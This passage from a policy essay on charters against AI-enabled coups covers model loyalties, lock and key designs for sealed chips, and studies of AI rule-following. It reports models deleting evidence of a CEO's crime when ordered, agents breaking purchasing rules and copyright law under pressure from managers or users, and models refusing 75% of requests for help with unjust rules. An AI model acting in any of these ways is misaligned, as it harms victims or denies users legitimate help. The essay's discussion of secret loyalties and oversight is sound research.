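Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could openly serve one leader, that somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Their recommendations include rules that forbid models to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent groups to the strongest capabilities. Law-following training deals mainly with open loyalty, so a charter would need the audits as well.

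A project can also escape its charter by exempting some models from it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the company told *Time* magazine that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. A charter should explicitly apply its rules for AI to every model the project runs, including versions built for a government customer.

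By 2026, models often kept rules like these, but not reliably enough for a charter to depend on them. In January 2026, Rivasseau ran 16 models in a simulated company (*I must delete the evidence*). The chief executive had harmed an employee who had found evidence of fraud, and then told the AI to delete that employee's messages. The AI complied at least in part in 105 of 160 runs, usually after reasoning openly about the crime. Two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI never did, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. The prompt told the models to obey the chief executive and protect profits, and stronger models have since replaced most of those tested. Still, the differences between models suggest that whoever chooses the model decides much of what a leader can get away with.

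Pressure from superiors is also a problem in more ordinary settings. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found that a rule in the instructions was not enough by itself. Demands from managers and financial incentives each led to large failures. Stating the penalty could make matters worse because it encouraged the models to weigh the fine against the gain, so instructions based on a charter should state the prohibition without the penalty.

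In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), agents built on open-weight models used far more copyrighted material when users told them to ignore legal constraints. Proprietary models were less affected, but people told to follow copyright law did so more faithfully than any of the models.

Models also err in the other direction. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), they declined 75% of requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A model like that might have refused to help the Philadelphia convention draft the US Constitution. An AI that checks only for legality could also help a president evade term limits, because presidents who have done so nearly always found a route that looked legal.

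### New models and old mistakes

Locking one model does not protect the next, which starts out readable on the project's training chips. A project that trains a new generation every six months must lock its models correctly 20 times in ten years. If it has a 97% chance of succeeding each time, the chance that it succeeds all 20 times is about 54%. The project could improve the odds by licensing the chips to train a model only after the founders have created and split its key.

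An irreversible lock makes its designers' mistakes permanent, and this is hard to avoid when designing sealed chips. Chips that stopped completely when their licence ran out would give the licensing states enormous power over everybody who used them. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow small or known-safe computations, even after a licence expired. Because the states couldn't easily force users to update the baseline, a loophole in it might stay open for good. Permanently approving a model as safe has the same flaw, since people may discover what it can do only years later.

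A "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser, would stop states from adding abusive ones. According to the companion report, it would also stop them from adding a restriction when a new danger appeared, or forcing users to fix a security flaw. A ratchet that only tightened rules could eventually prohibit the project from repairing its own mistakes. Programming limits on future rules would be possible in principle, but Petrie and colleagues think it is probably infeasible for early versions. They add that the people with the power to set the rules might not choose to restrict themselves.

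Locks that expire let people correct mistakes, but they last only if every renewal succeeds. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing, a lock renewed annually has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Founders can limit the harm from a failed renewal by choosing what happens when a lock lapses. If the project's largest training chips stop but its hospital software keeps running, leaders gain little by blocking a renewal, and a few governments can't threaten patient care to win concessions.

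Two founders might be enough to halt the machines, since others can start them again. Destroying the last copy of a model's weights or its key should have the highest threshold, perhaps the same six founders who could unlock the weights. A sealed chip that detects a break-in can wipe itself at once without their approval, provided that the founders keep an encrypted copy somewhere else.
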